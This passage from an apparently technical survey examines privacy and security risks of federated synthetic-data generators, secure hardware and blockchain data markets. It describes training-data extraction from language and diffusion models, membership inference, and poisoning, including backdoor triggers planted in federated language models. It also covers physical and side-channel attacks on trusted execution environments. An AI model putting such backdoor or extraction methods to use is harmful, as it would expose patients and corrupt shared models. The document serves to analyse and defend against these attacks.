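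Valadi and colleagues considered only coordinators that follow the rules and have no generative model to help them guess the images. They used one target image per setting. They warn that their conclusion does not cover common medical imaging set-ups, where small networks and low-resolution images resemble the cases where their attack worked. One of the vulnerable networks leaked images even with 16 small photographs in a batch.

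They also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. With only two participants, each can subtract its own contribution and obtain the other's exact update, even with secure aggregation. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that gradient inversion could expose patient information, and the project was not extended. The pilot used tables of patient data instead of images, and Valadi and colleagues leave open whether the resistance they found applies to tables. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's experiments, the coordinator completely recovered a batch of 64 records from the sensor readings, which were tabular data.

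## Attacks on finished generators, on training and on secure hardware

Even if the three hospitals put so many records into every update that gradient inversion recovers nothing, the finished generator may still expose a patient. A drug company that receives it can generate as many records as it likes. If the generator has memorised a patient's record, meaning that it stored details specific to that record as well as patterns that many records share, those details may appear in the output.

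### Training records that come back out

The clearest evidence of memorisation comes from large public models. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in usage fees.

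The first extraction from diffusion models also dates from 2023. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the 350,000 images that occurred most often in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They generated 500 images from each caption and found near-copies of 109 of the originals, only 0.03% of a set chosen for its many duplicates. They found no copies of the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's output, but Google's Imagen reproduced three of the 500 unusual images they tried.

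A hospital's generator could do better or worse than these models. It trains on far fewer records and repeats each one more often. The pooled brain-scan model of Shaji and colleagues made 2,000 passes over the same 7,321 scans, and nobody tested it for copies. Duplicates are also harder to remove in federated training, because a patient treated at two hospitals appears in both datasets and neither hospital can see the other's.

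In the federated experiment closest to an extraction test, Gulati and colleagues hid pictures of clothes among one client's digits, and the system without DP reproduced them. Those pictures made up between 1% and 5% of the client's data, so the experiment shows that such a system can reproduce a small group of records, but not that it would reproduce a single patient's record.

### Guessing who was in the data

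An attacker can learn that Anna's record was in the training data even if the generator never copies it. Suppose, however, that the generator reproduces frequencies accurately and the drug company draws 10,000 synthetic patients. If 200 of the 1,000 real patients share Anna's combination of age, sex and diagnosis, about 2,000 synthetic patients will have it. Without Anna's record, there would be about 1,992. Chance typically moves such a count by about 40, so the company learns almost nothing about whether her record was used.

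When Anna is the only patient with her combination of attributes, about ten synthetic patients will share it if her record was in the training data, and none will if it was not. Rare patients are the most exposed because no other record would have produced the same output.

Real attacks train many imitation generators, half of them with the target's record and half without, and learn to tell the two groups' outputs apart. The attacker needs the target's record and a sample of similar people. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks on three older types of generator, using three datasets of census and bank data and 100 unusual records for each of the nine combinations. In most combinations, the attack did noticeably better than guessing for a large share of these records (an AUC of at least 0.6), and for some the AUC exceeded 0.8.

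Ordinary people were also at risk. Yao and colleagues tested every record in one dataset against one generator, and the attack reached 0.6 or more for 20% of them. Against two diffusion models for tables, it identified more than 10% of the people in the training data with no false positives. Although this is a minority, an attacker who accuses only when certain can do these people real harm.

None of these generators used DP. With the budget worked out earlier for the three hospitals ($\rho = 0.2$), the best possible attacker would guess Anna's membership correctly only about 62% of the time.

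### The distance to the nearest real record

Imitation generators are expensive to train, so companies and researchers often use a cheaper test. They compute each synthetic record's distance to its closest record in the training data (DCR), and do the same for real records that they kept out of training, the holdout. If the synthetic records are no closer than the holdout records, the dataset passes. The usual criterion compares the 5th percentile of the two lists of distances:

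$$P_{5}\big(d(\text{synthetic}, \text{training})\big) \ge P_{5}\big(d(\text{holdout}, \text{training})\big)$$

With 1,000 synthetic records, this comparison depends on the 50th-smallest distance. Up to 49 records can therefore be near-copies of real patients, as long as the others are far enough from the real records. Many companies also count exact copies, but a copy of Anna's record with her age changed by a year isn't counted. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, constructed a dataset that reproduced every outlier in the training data and still passed.

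*Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) uses another version of the test, measuring the share of synthetic records that lie closer to a training record than to a holdout record. The share should be about 50% if the generator's output is not biased towards the training records. This is a sensible check for wholesale copying, but it can miss a small number of copies. If ten of 1,000 synthetic records copy real patients and the rest show no bias, the expected share is 50.5%, and chance alone typically moves it by 1.6 points.

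Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 synthetic tables with the three older generators. In seven of the nine combinations, every table passed, even when they added two similar tests. The attacks worked about as well on tables that passed as on tables that failed.

Some developers use the average distance as a score instead of a pass mark, assuming that a greater distance means more privacy. If so, attacks should succeed less often as the distance grows. For one of the diffusion models, however, the correlation between distance and attack success was positive, at 0.47. With only ten trained models, that could be chance, but nothing in the results supports the assumption.

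Using the test can also leak private information. Some companies filter out any synthetic record that lies too close to a real one, and Ganev and De Cristofaro show that this leaves holes in the synthetic data where the real people are. The 2021 proposal for the holdout test had already warned against deleting exact matches, because their absence from a large enough dataset reveals them.

The scores can also leak information, because they are computed from the real records without noise. If a platform lets users compute them, an attacker can run the test with and without Anna's record among the synthetic ones and see whether the count of exact copies changes. Ganev and De Cristofaro extended this into an attack that needs only one trained generator and its scores. Across five datasets, it recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data, with no false positives.

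Training the generator with DP did not stop the attack, because the scores are computed from the real records, and the post-processing guarantee doesn't cover computations that use those records again. A company could add noise to the scores, but every new synthetic dataset would then use more of the privacy budget. Somebody who only downloads a finished table can't run this attack, though the membership attacks of Yao and colleagues would still work.

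Ganev and De Cristofaro's review covers twelve companies that sell synthetic data. All twelve used such tests or filters, nearly all advertised compliance with privacy laws, and five did not offer DP. Ganev also co-authored the other study and works for SAS, which bought one of the twelve companies, so the two papers are not fully independent of each other or of the industry.

A better test is to attack the generator before releasing it. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend this even for generators with DP, since it can expose a faulty implementation. But a failed attack is only weak evidence of privacy, because a better one may succeed. The amount of training required is also a serious obstacle for federated generators. Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 imitation models per target record for the older generators and 20 for the diffusion models, and few hospitals could train a brain-scan generator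 even 20 times.

### Participants who send false updates

A participating hospital, or someone who has broken into its computers, can also damage the shared model on purpose. Researchers call this poisoning.

In the earlier example, the hospitals' copies of one parameter were 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, and the weighted average was 2.5. Suppose the smallest hospital, with 100 of the 1,000 records, wants the average to be 10. Its weight is 0.1, so it only has to send 76 instead of 1.0:

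$$0.1 \times 76 + 0.3 \times 2.0 + 0.6 \times 3.0 = 10$$

It could get the same effect by overstating its number of records, since the coordinator takes that number on trust.

A crude attack of this kind ruins the model, so someone will notice. A hidden trigger (or backdoor) is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until a particular input appears. A participant with an interest in a certain drug could teach a generator of medical letters to recommend it whenever the letter mentions one rare symptom. Ordinary quality tests would rarely include that symptom. If other developers trained models on the synthetic letters, those models might pick up the bias too.

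Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight attackers who could send any update they liked were enough to make the model produce their chosen word half the time. Attackers who could only falsify their training text, and then had to train honestly on it, needed to control 400 participants for the same result.

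Free-riding harms the other participants less but is even easier. A free-rider does no training, returns the model it received, perhaps with a little noise added, and still gets the finished generator. If the third hospital sent back the starting value of 2.0, the average would be 1.9 instead of 2.5, and the generator would learn nothing from that hospital's 600 patients. Participants have more reason to free-ride if they are paid per record.

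The standard defense is robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average with a rule that a few extreme values can't move very far. One such rule clips every update to a maximum length, as DP training does. If no hospital may change the parameter by more than 1.0, the dishonest one can send at most 3.0, and the average reaches 2.7 instead of 10. Another rule takes the median. The median of 76, 2.0 and 3.0 is 3.0, and it would stay 3.0 if the attacker sent a larger value.

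Robust aggregation needs an honest majority, so with three hospitals it fails if two collude. It also can't distinguish an attacker from a hospital whose patients differ from the others'. If the third hospital treats mostly children, its updates will look extreme, and a rule that discards extreme updates will produce a generator that represents children poorly.

Poisoning seems much less dangerous in federations of phones than early demonstrations implied. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier studies assumed an unrealistic share of attackers, and finds that simple defences hold up well under realistic conditions. This may not apply to a federation of three hospitals, where a single dishonest hospital is a third of the participants.

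### Checking updates that nobody can see

The coordinator must see individual updates to clip them or take their median, but secure aggregation is designed to hide them. A hospital's masked message looks like a random number whether the true value is 1.0 or 76. The coordinator might notice that the total is strange, but it can't tell which hospital caused it.

A compromise is to split the participants into groups, which works with many phones but not with three hospitals. If 5,000 phones form 50 groups of 100, the coordinator sees 50 sums and can drop the unusual ones, but each phone is hidden in a group of 100 instead of 5,000.

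Cryptography offers a way to check a number without seeing it. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose the hospitals agree that every entry of an update, after conversion to a whole number, must lie between 0 and 15. A participant then proves that it knows four values $b_0$ to $b_3$ such that

$$b_i(b_i - 1) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 8b_3 + 4b_2 + 2b_1 + b_0 = \text{the number behind its mask}$$

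The first equation forces each value to be 0 or 1. The number 9 passes because its binary digits are 1, 0, 0 and 1, but 76 cannot pass because four binary digits represent at most 15. *RoFL* (Lycklama and colleagues, 2023) uses proofs of this kind to limit the size of encrypted updates. The work these proofs require grows with the number of parameters, which is a problem for large generators, and a persistent attacker can still plant a trigger by staying within the limit in every round.

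Secure hardware resolves more of the conflict. A TEE can open the updates, apply a median or any other rule, and show the operator only the result. Participants can also use TEEs. In Intel's OpenFL, as described by Daly and colleagues, the server's TEE checks which code ran in each participant's TEE before accepting the update.

In Google's own system, the data centre computes the updates, so a dishonest phone can lie about its data but can't send an arbitrary update. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, it took 400 attackers to succeed when they could only falsify their data, compared with eight when they could send arbitrary updates.

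False records remain possible under all these schemes. An invented patient with plausible blood values passes a size check, and attested code will train on it. Unlawful material, such as images of abuse or files collected without consent, can get through the same way. A program inside the TEE could screen for known illegal images, but it would catch only problems its author anticipated. Later inspection may be impossible, because Google's key service is designed to stop releasing the decryption keys after a set time, for instance 30 days. An investigator who suspects a problem after that would have the model but no data to examine. An auditor can visit three hospitals and read their files on site, but cannot do the same for the 17.8 million uploads behind one of Google's keyboard models.

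Client auditing doesn't help against any of these attacks, because the phones that act as auditors in Takagi and Hasegawa's system check the coordinator, not each other. Each auditing phone does a small, constant amount of work. The auditors are chosen at random, which makes the check hard to cheat. If an attacker controls a tenth of all phones, the chance that it controls all eight auditors is $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million.

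The coordinator is a potential threat because it can invent fake participants, which *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) calls a major challenge for cryptographic secure aggregation. A TEE limits the damage these participants can do, but only while its hardware is uncompromised.

### Cheap devices that expose sealed memory

In 2025, three groups of attacks showed that somebody who can open a server can defeat its TEE with inexpensive equipment, by placing a small circuit board between the processor and the memory. A fourth group followed in September 2026.

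| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Cost and access |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | The key with which an Intel SGX machine signs its attestations | Under $1,000, physical access |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | Under €50, limited physical access |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine | Under $1,000, physical access |
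| DDRop (2026) | Interference with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD; forged attestations on Intel TDX | Small, low-cost device, physical access |

The prices matter because the case for TEEs had rested partly on the expense of attacking them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment in *TEE.fail*, but they built theirs with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap also used second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers had the key within 45 minutes. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the attack leaves no trace. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* that their device runs at the memory's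 normal speed and takes minutes to install.

Stolen attestation keys are worse for the hospitals than a leak from one machine, because whoever has one can sign a false report for any computer. A hospital would check the signature, see the fingerprint of the program it approved, and send the decryption key for its records, which would then be readable on an ordinary server. Chuang and colleagues did something similar with Nvidia's secure graphics processors, which matter for training generators. They passed Nvidia's attestation check with a report from another computer while running the work without protection.

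Intel and AMD do not dispute the findings, but reply that they never promised their products would withstand an attacker with physical access. Intel (2025) cited its own 2021 publication, declined to register the flaws as vulnerabilities, and advised customers to find out how well a platform is physically protected. It added that an optional integrity mode on newer processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to the attack of that name, which affects newer processors. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD states that it plans no mitigations.

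Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to the manufacturers' decision to weaken the encryption so that it could cover a terabyte of memory. Earlier Intel processors used stronger encryption but protected only up to 512 megabytes. The researchers report that, according to Intel, no software update can change this on existing processors, so they expect such attacks to work for the foreseeable future.

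### Leaks that need no screwdriver

An operator can also watch a TEE through side channels such as memory access patterns. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these channels reveal on AMD's confidential virtual machines without physical access. Several of the researchers work at Google, and one of their targets was the code Google uses to discover new words for its keyboard, which counts common entries across many phones with DP.

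They tested whether an operator who supplied all the other entries could tell which of two websites one person had visited. The operator could, because an entry that nobody else had submitted made the program do visibly more work. On a simplified version of the code, the operator guessed right every time. In a harder test, the operator tried to identify which of 301 revealing websites (those with national endings, for example) a person had visited. This attack scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing from general popularity) to 1 (always right).

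The published counts were properly noisy throughout, but DP did not hide how the program behaved while it ran. Zhang and colleagues added a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average for a strong guarantee, which hid the leak in one stage of the program but not in another.

All of this concerns counting, whereas training a generator does much the same arithmetic on every record and so may leak less. Reading in letters of different lengths could still reveal something. None of these studies measured how much training leaks.

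A malicious program inside the TEE is far more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues wrote one that passed data to the operator at 497 kilobits per second without errors, fast enough to leak a ten-kilobyte patient file in about a sixth of a second. A buyer of data access who supplies the program and also controls the machine could mount this attack. Google's training system lets program authors keep secret the step that transforms each user's data, and Daly and colleagues concede that side channels limit the guarantee in that case.

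The manufacturers treat most of these channels as the application developer's responsibility. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), who studied Intel's equivalent technology in *TDXRay*, object that developers lack practical tools even to measure the leaks. The maintainers of the affected projects acknowledged Zhang and colleagues' findings and said they were working on stronger protection.

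Two attacks from 2026 go beyond side channels. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets a malicious host read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge their attestations. *SKYFALL*, which The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered alongside it in November, recovers protected data from inside AMD processors. AMD registered that flaw as a vulnerability, which it had not done for the physical attacks. So attackers no longer need physical access, and a hacker who takes over the operator's software could do the same as the operator.

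Even when the hardware is sound, a hospital may not know where its data is going. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which a connection meant for a genuine TEE could end at a compromised machine without the user noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages was among those affected.

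### When the operator is the likely attacker

The risk from these attacks depends on who runs the server and what that party could gain. If the three hospitals rent a machine from a large cloud company, the company has little use for their records and a lot to lose. The realistic threats are a bribed technician, a hacker or a government. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and state surveillance as possible routes of attack. Locked buildings and staff checks help against a bribed technician, but the hospitals are then relying on the company's conduct as well as on the processor.

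Many blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home, as long as it provides a valid attestation. The operator is then a stranger with unlimited physical access to the hardware and, often, a financial motive to attack it. Chuang and colleagues extracted the master key of Secret, a network for confidential smart contracts with a market value of about $57 million, which broke the confidentiality of all its contracts. Since then, some networks have begun to verify that machines are in known data centres or to accept only listed processors. These checks work, but they make users rely again on a trusted company, which the networks were designed to avoid.

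A federation that puts the TEE in one of its own hospitals is close to the second case, because the host has physical access and is perhaps the party most interested in the other hospitals' patients. A server at a neutral data centre is safer, though it may cost more.

Google's system is a special case because it is supposed to protect users from Google, which owns the machines. Because the source code and logs are public, Google can't secretly change the program, but users still have to trust it not to attack its own hardware. An independent gateway that relays the uploads makes such an attack harder. Zhang and colleagues note that an operator would need the gateway's help to steer one person's data to a tampered machine.

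Google's engineers don't rely on the hardware alone either. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) write that they expect researchers to keep finding new side channels, so they run secure aggregation inside the TEE. The server's memory then never holds an individual's data unencrypted, and each phone needs to send only one message. If the hardware fails, the attacker finds only encrypted contributions and their noisy total. So far this second layer covers only sums and counts. Google's keyboard training needs the decrypted text inside the TEE, where a compromised processor would expose it.

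## How blockchain data markets are designed, and what prototypes have shown

In a blockchain data market, smart contracts determine who may use the records and who gets paid, which secure aggregation and secure hardware do not. Training takes place off the blockchain because every computer in the network repeats whatever a contract computes, so even a small training run would take far too much computation.

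### From the listing to the payment

Suppose the largest of the three hospitals sells a drug company the right to train a generator on its 600 records for 6,000 euros. Market designs differ in the details, but a typical job looks like this:

| Step | On the ledger | Off the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital lists the dataset | A description, a price and perhaps a fingerprint (hash) of the files | The files |
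| The hospital sets the permitted programs | The programs' identifiers | The code, and somebody's judgement that it is safe |
| The drug company locks its payment | 6,000 euros' worth of digital currency in the contract's account | Any negotiation beforehand |
| The program runs beside the data | Nothing | The whole training run |
| The operator posts a proof | A hash, a signature or an attestation | The finished generator |
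| The contract releases the payment | The transfer | Delivery of the generator |

When Ocean Protocol (2020), a data-market project started in 2017, announced compute-to-data, it said that blockchain removed the need to trust a central middleman. According to its white paper, a hospital that publishes a dataset there creates a unique token to represent it, plus datatokens that buyers spend to get access.

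No program may run on a newly listed dataset until the hospital permits it. According to Ocean Protocol's *Datasets & Algorithms*, the hospital can permit selected programs by their identifiers, or all programs in a network or marketplace. It can also permit raw algorithms, which the buyer supplies without listing them first. The documentation calls these "most prone to data escape". The drug company then pays. On the project's computing network, buyers put the money in escrow before the job starts, according to Ocean Protocol's website.

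Ocean Protocol's *Workflow* lists 36 steps for a job, and only one involves the blockchain. In that step, the provider, a server program that the hospital runs, checks on the blockchain that the buyer has ordered the dataset, the program and the computing time. According to Ocean Protocol's *Architecture*, the provider holds the credentials for the hospital's storage. It starts the job in an isolated container, which loads the data and the program, runs the program, returns the output and logs to the buyer, and then deletes everything, including itself.

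The 36 steps don't include posting a proof that the program ran correctly. If the hospital trained the generator on 60 records instead of 600, or returned last year's model, the ledger would show the same order and payment. The buyer no longer has to trust a middleman but does have to trust the seller to train and deliver the right model.

### What leaves with the result

The seller takes a risk too, because the buyer gets whatever the program outputs. Ocean Protocol's *Compute to data* gives the example of a hospital that lets an algorithm calculate its patients' average age without revealing any other details. If the buyer can filter which patients are included, the averages can reveal one person's age. Suppose the 600 patients are 50.00 years old on average, and the 599 who don't share Anna's postcode and month of birth are 49.96 on average. Their ages add up to 30,000 and about 29,926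 years, so Anna is about 74.

A generator has millions of parameters, so it can reveal far more about the records than an average can. Compute-to-data doesn't guarantee that a program aggregates or anonymises the data enough to minimise this risk, though some programs do. Ocean's founder, Trent McConaghy, argued in 2020 that the computation does so. The hospital has to read the code and confirm, for instance, that it trains with DP. It also has to add up the privacy budgets of all its customers, since ten buyers who each train a generator at $\varepsilon = 1$ can together learn as much about Anna as one buyer at $\varepsilon = 10$.

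### Three places to run the program

In compute-to-data, the seller runs the buyer's program. Other markets use a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a third party's machine or let many sellers train one model together.

| | Compute-to-data | TEE market | Federated market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains | The seller's server | A protected area on anyone's machine | Each seller, with other computers combining the updates |
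| Evidence of the work | The seller's word | An attestation | Hashes of the results, or votes on them |
| What can expose patients | The output | The output and flaws in the hardware | The output and the updates |
| Whom the buyer relies on | The seller | The processor's manufacturer | Most of the sellers and of the combining computers |

In a TEE market, the contract can store the fingerprint of the approved program and pay only when it receives an attestation with the same fingerprint, so the seller can't swap the program. If the attestation also covers the fingerprint of the dataset, the seller can't swap the data after listing it either. However, the contract would also accept an attestation forged with an extracted signing key, and researchers have extracted such keys.

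*D2M* (Srivastava, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier market of this type, PiLi, which combines TEEs with a permissioned blockchain that only approved members can join. In the computing market iExec, a single contract holds the tokens in escrow, checks the parties' signatures and validates the submitted results, according to an audit by ConsenSys Diligence (2020).

### What each contribution is worth

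With several sellers, the contract has to divide the payment. Paying by the number of records is simple but ignores how useful the records are. Suppose hospitals A and B treat many of the same patients, while C's patients are different. Let $v$ be the value of a model trained on a group's records, for instance the number of percentage points by which it beats the drug company's current model:

- $v(A) = v(B) = 10$ and $v(C) = 4$
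- $v(AB) = 12$ and $v(AC) = v(BC) = 14$
- $v(ABC) = 16$

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, lets the sellers join one at a time, records how much each adds, and averages over all possible orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 10 | 4 |
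| C, A, B | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The shares add up to 16, the value of the full model. Of a 10,000-euro fee, A and B would each get 3,750 euros and C 2,500. C keeps the full value of its records because nobody else has similar ones, while A and B split the value of their overlap. For $n$ sellers, the formula for seller $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

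where $S$ runs over all groups of sellers without $i$, including the empty one.

A seller can exploit this rule by joining twice. If A registers its records again under a second name, its two identities earn 3.67 each, or 7.33 in total, while B's share falls from 6 to 4.67. Comparing fingerprints would catch an identical copy, but changing one character in the copy changes its fingerprint.

Shapley payments also take a lot of computation, because they involve training a model for each possible group of sellers. Three sellers require seven training runs, and 20 require more than a million. Srivastava and colleagues list this computation among the weaknesses of earlier markets, and designers have mostly turned to rules that need less of it.

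It is also unclear what $v$ should measure for generators. If the drug company measures how closely the synthetic patients resemble real ones, a generator that copies its training records scores very well, and hospitals would earn the most from patients whose records it copied, in violation of their privacy.

### Looking before buying

Before any of this, the drug company will want to know whether the data are worth buying. But once the hospital shows its records, the company has them and no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

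Wong, Torkamani and colleagues (2025), in *PrivaDE*, address it with cryptography. The buyer owns a model, and the two parties jointly calculate a score for how much the seller's data would improve it:

1. The seller commits to every record, which means publishing a sealed value that it can't later change. It then picks a small subset to represent the whole dataset.
2. The buyer picks random records, and the seller proves in zero knowledge that each one resembles some record in the subset. If a tenth of the records resembled nothing in the subset, 50 such checks would miss this with a probability of only $0.9^{50}$, about 0.5%.
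3. The parties run the buyer's model on the subset under encryption, and the seller proves that the calculation was correct.
4. They combine the results into a score without showing each other their inputs.

The score combines the model's average error $l$ on the subset, the model's uncertainty $u$ and the diversity $d$ of the records, for example as $\alpha l + \beta u + \gamma d$ with weights that the buyer chooses. Large errors suggest that the model can still learn from this data. The live part of the protocol took as little as 45 seconds for a small network that reads digits, and under 15 minutes for models with millions of parameters. To reach these times, the buyer can use a smaller copy of the model and reveals its middle layers to the seller. A smart contract holds deposits, and a party that stops cooperating loses its deposit.

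PrivaDE assumes that the data are authentic, and its score depends heavily on this. Wrong labels also produce large errors, and random records are very diverse, so invented data could score well. Generators make fabrication easier. A hospital could train one on its 600 real patients and list 6,000 invented ones with plausible blood values. Wong and colleagues suggest signatures from the original data source or a trusted authority. If a laboratory signs its own results, the contract can check the signature, but this only helps if the laboratory is honest.

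The score can leak information. The cryptography guarantees a correct calculation with whatever model the buyer enters, so a dishonest buyer might enter one that makes confident predictions about everybody except a person with Anna's rare combination of illnesses. If Anna's record is in the subset, the uncertainty rises, and the buyer learns from the score that she was a patient at the hospital. Adding noise would limit this, but each price enquiry would then use some of the hospital's privacy budget, even if the buyer didn't buy the data. Shapley shares on a public ledger also leak information, because anyone can use them to work out which hospitals' patients overlap.

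Selling one person's record can also reveal information about other people. Suppose Anna and her sister would each lose 100 euros' worth of privacy if a buyer learned about a hereditary disease in the family, and the sale of either sister's record alone causes 80 euros of the other's loss. If her sister sells, Anna has only 20 euros' worth of privacy left to lose, so an offer slightly above 20 euros is enough to persuade her. The same holds for her sister. The buyer gets both records for a little over 40 euros, while the sisters together lose 200 euros' worth of privacy.

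*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses markets of this kind and finds that such spillovers lower the price of data and lead people to share too much. Under some conditions, shutting the market down would leave people better off. Competition between buyers doesn't solve the problem. The paper proposes a mediator that processes the data before sharing it, but blockchain markets set out to remove this sort of intermediary, and even a smart contract that recorded the sister's consent perfectly would have no record of Anna's.

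### Prototypes that train classifiers

Most prototypes so far train models that sort inputs into categories, which are easier to test than generators. *Ownership preserving AI Market Places using Blockchain* (Somy, Kannan and colleagues at IBM Research, 2020) describes a system built on Hyperledger Fabric, blockchain software for groups of approved members. The data owner divides a dataset among several cloud companies, which train a model together. Each company posts a hash of the portion it received, and the owner checks that the hash matches the portion it sent.

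The ledger could record about 70 models per second on a network of 12 computers, and about 30 per second with 24. The prototype shows that keeping records of this kind adds little overhead. Its privacy protection is weaker, because the patient records leave their owner. No company has the whole dataset, but a company that receives 200 patients' files can read all of them.

In OmniLytics, by Liang, Li and colleagues (2021), the records stay with their owners and the contract averages the updates. The buyer keeps most of the model secret and publishes a small part on the blockchain. Data owners train that part on their own records, then upload their results in groups of four, with masks that cancel when the contract adds up each group's results. The contract discards groups that look unusual and splits the reward evenly among the members of the remaining groups. In a test with handwritten digits,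 the buyer's model reached 62% accuracy with the buyer's own data and 83% with the market's help.

The published part had only 5,701 parameters, but an Ethereum block had room for at most 250, so Liang and colleagues had to divide the work among many contracts. At that rate, one copy of a generator with a million parameters would fill 4,000 blocks. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so this would take one participant more than 13 hours per round.

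The protection against bad updates also had a limit. When 16% of the data owners uploaded random numbers, accuracy fell to 57% with the stricter of two settings and to 25% with the other, which is worse than the buyer's model alone. Group size probably explains this, because the contract has no access to individual updates and one bad member makes the whole group's update bad. With 16% bad members, the chance that a group of four has none is $0.84^4$, or about 50%, and the filter works only if fewer than half of the groups are bad. Honest members of a rejected group also earn nothing.

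Four is also a small group for protecting privacy. Participants in federated training have recovered exact sentences from the sum of four others' updates. OmniLytics puts the sums on a public blockchain, where anyone can study them, including with attacks invented later. Nobody can delete them, which makes them hard to reconcile with a patient's legal right to erasure.

D2M, from December 2025, moves the heavy work off the ledger. It is an auction followed by federated training:

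1. A buyer posts a bid with the amount, descriptive tags for the data it wants, a model, and the accuracy it needs. The highest bid wins.
2. The contract finds sellers whose datasets have the right tags.
3. In each round, a random group of computers samples some sellers, collects their updates and picks one to apply to the model.
4. Each computer posts the hash of its result. If enough of them agree, the result stands. Otherwise a larger group repeats the round.
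5. Once the model is accurate enough, the contract pays 30% of the bid to the computers and 70% to the sellers.

In step 4, a result's score is the sum of $(2c - C)\,C$ over the groups so far, where $C$ is the size of the group and $c$ is the number of members that posted this result. A group of five adds 25 to the score if all its members post the result, and 5 if only three do. The system accepts the result when the score exceeds a threshold. The honest computers' results must be identical to the last digit, since any rounding difference changes the hash.

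D2M splits the sellers' 70% share according to how often the algorithm sampled each seller, and it samples sellers more often if their updates have improved the model. This method takes much less computation than Shapley values because it needs no separate training run for each group of sellers.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the system with 50 to 200 simulated sellers. It reached almost 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, 90% on pictures of clothes and 56.5% on small colour photographs. Accuracy fell by less than 3% when up to 30% of the computers were dishonest, but above that share it declined noticeably on the photographs. They also prove that honesty is the most profitable strategy for sellers and computers, assuming the expected gain from bribery is smaller than the expected loss from getting caught. They leave buyers' collusion and fake bids to future work. The contract matches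 data by tags that somebody has to supply, and these tags are not evidence of what the files contain.

Srivastava and colleagues call D2M privacy-preserving because the data stay with the sellers. However, the computers see each seller's update individually. To guard against bad sellers, the rule in step 3 applies only the sampled update closest to the average, rather than combining them all. A seller sampled in two successive rounds can therefore subtract the old model from the new one and get one seller's exact update. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this exposure of individual updates. The experiments measured accuracy and running time, but not how much an attacker could recover.

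### Prototypes that train generators

*Generating Synthetic Data in a Secure Federated General Adversarial Networks* (Veeraragavan and Nygård, 2022), from the Cancer Registry of Norway, describes a system that lets health registries generate synthetic patients together. Each registry trains a generator and its critic on its own records, encrypts the parameters, and writes them to a shared ledger with hashes of the real and synthetic data it used. The encryption allows a program to average the parameters without decrypting them.

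At the start, a contract splits the decryption key into pieces, gives one to each registry and destroys the original. An auditor who later collects the pieces can decrypt the history, check every step and see which registry contributed what.

The paper describes an architecture but reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet on quality or speed. The registries are supposed to continue training from the averaged parameters without using the key, but the paper doesn't explain how they would do this while the parameters are encrypted. The design adds no DP noise, so the finished generator could reveal information about patients. The audit feature creates a permanent archive of every update, which the registries could decrypt together at any time.

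J.P. Morgan's *FedSyn* (2025) combines a GAN, federated training and DP so that banks can make synthetic data together. The team tested it on handwritten digits and small photographs, not on bank records. The paper proposes that a permissioned blockchain network, such as the bank's own Liink, could delegate the averaging step of federated training to an entity that the members trust. The bank says the system is "not in production".

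The most detailed prototype appeared in November 2026. In Das, Banerjee and Mohanty's *iGRAIL* (2026), hospitals train a GAN together and use its synthetic patients to supplement their own data when they train a model that predicts disease. Each hospital encrypts and signs its update, and a smart contract decides whether to admit it:

$$v = a \times I \times S \times F$$

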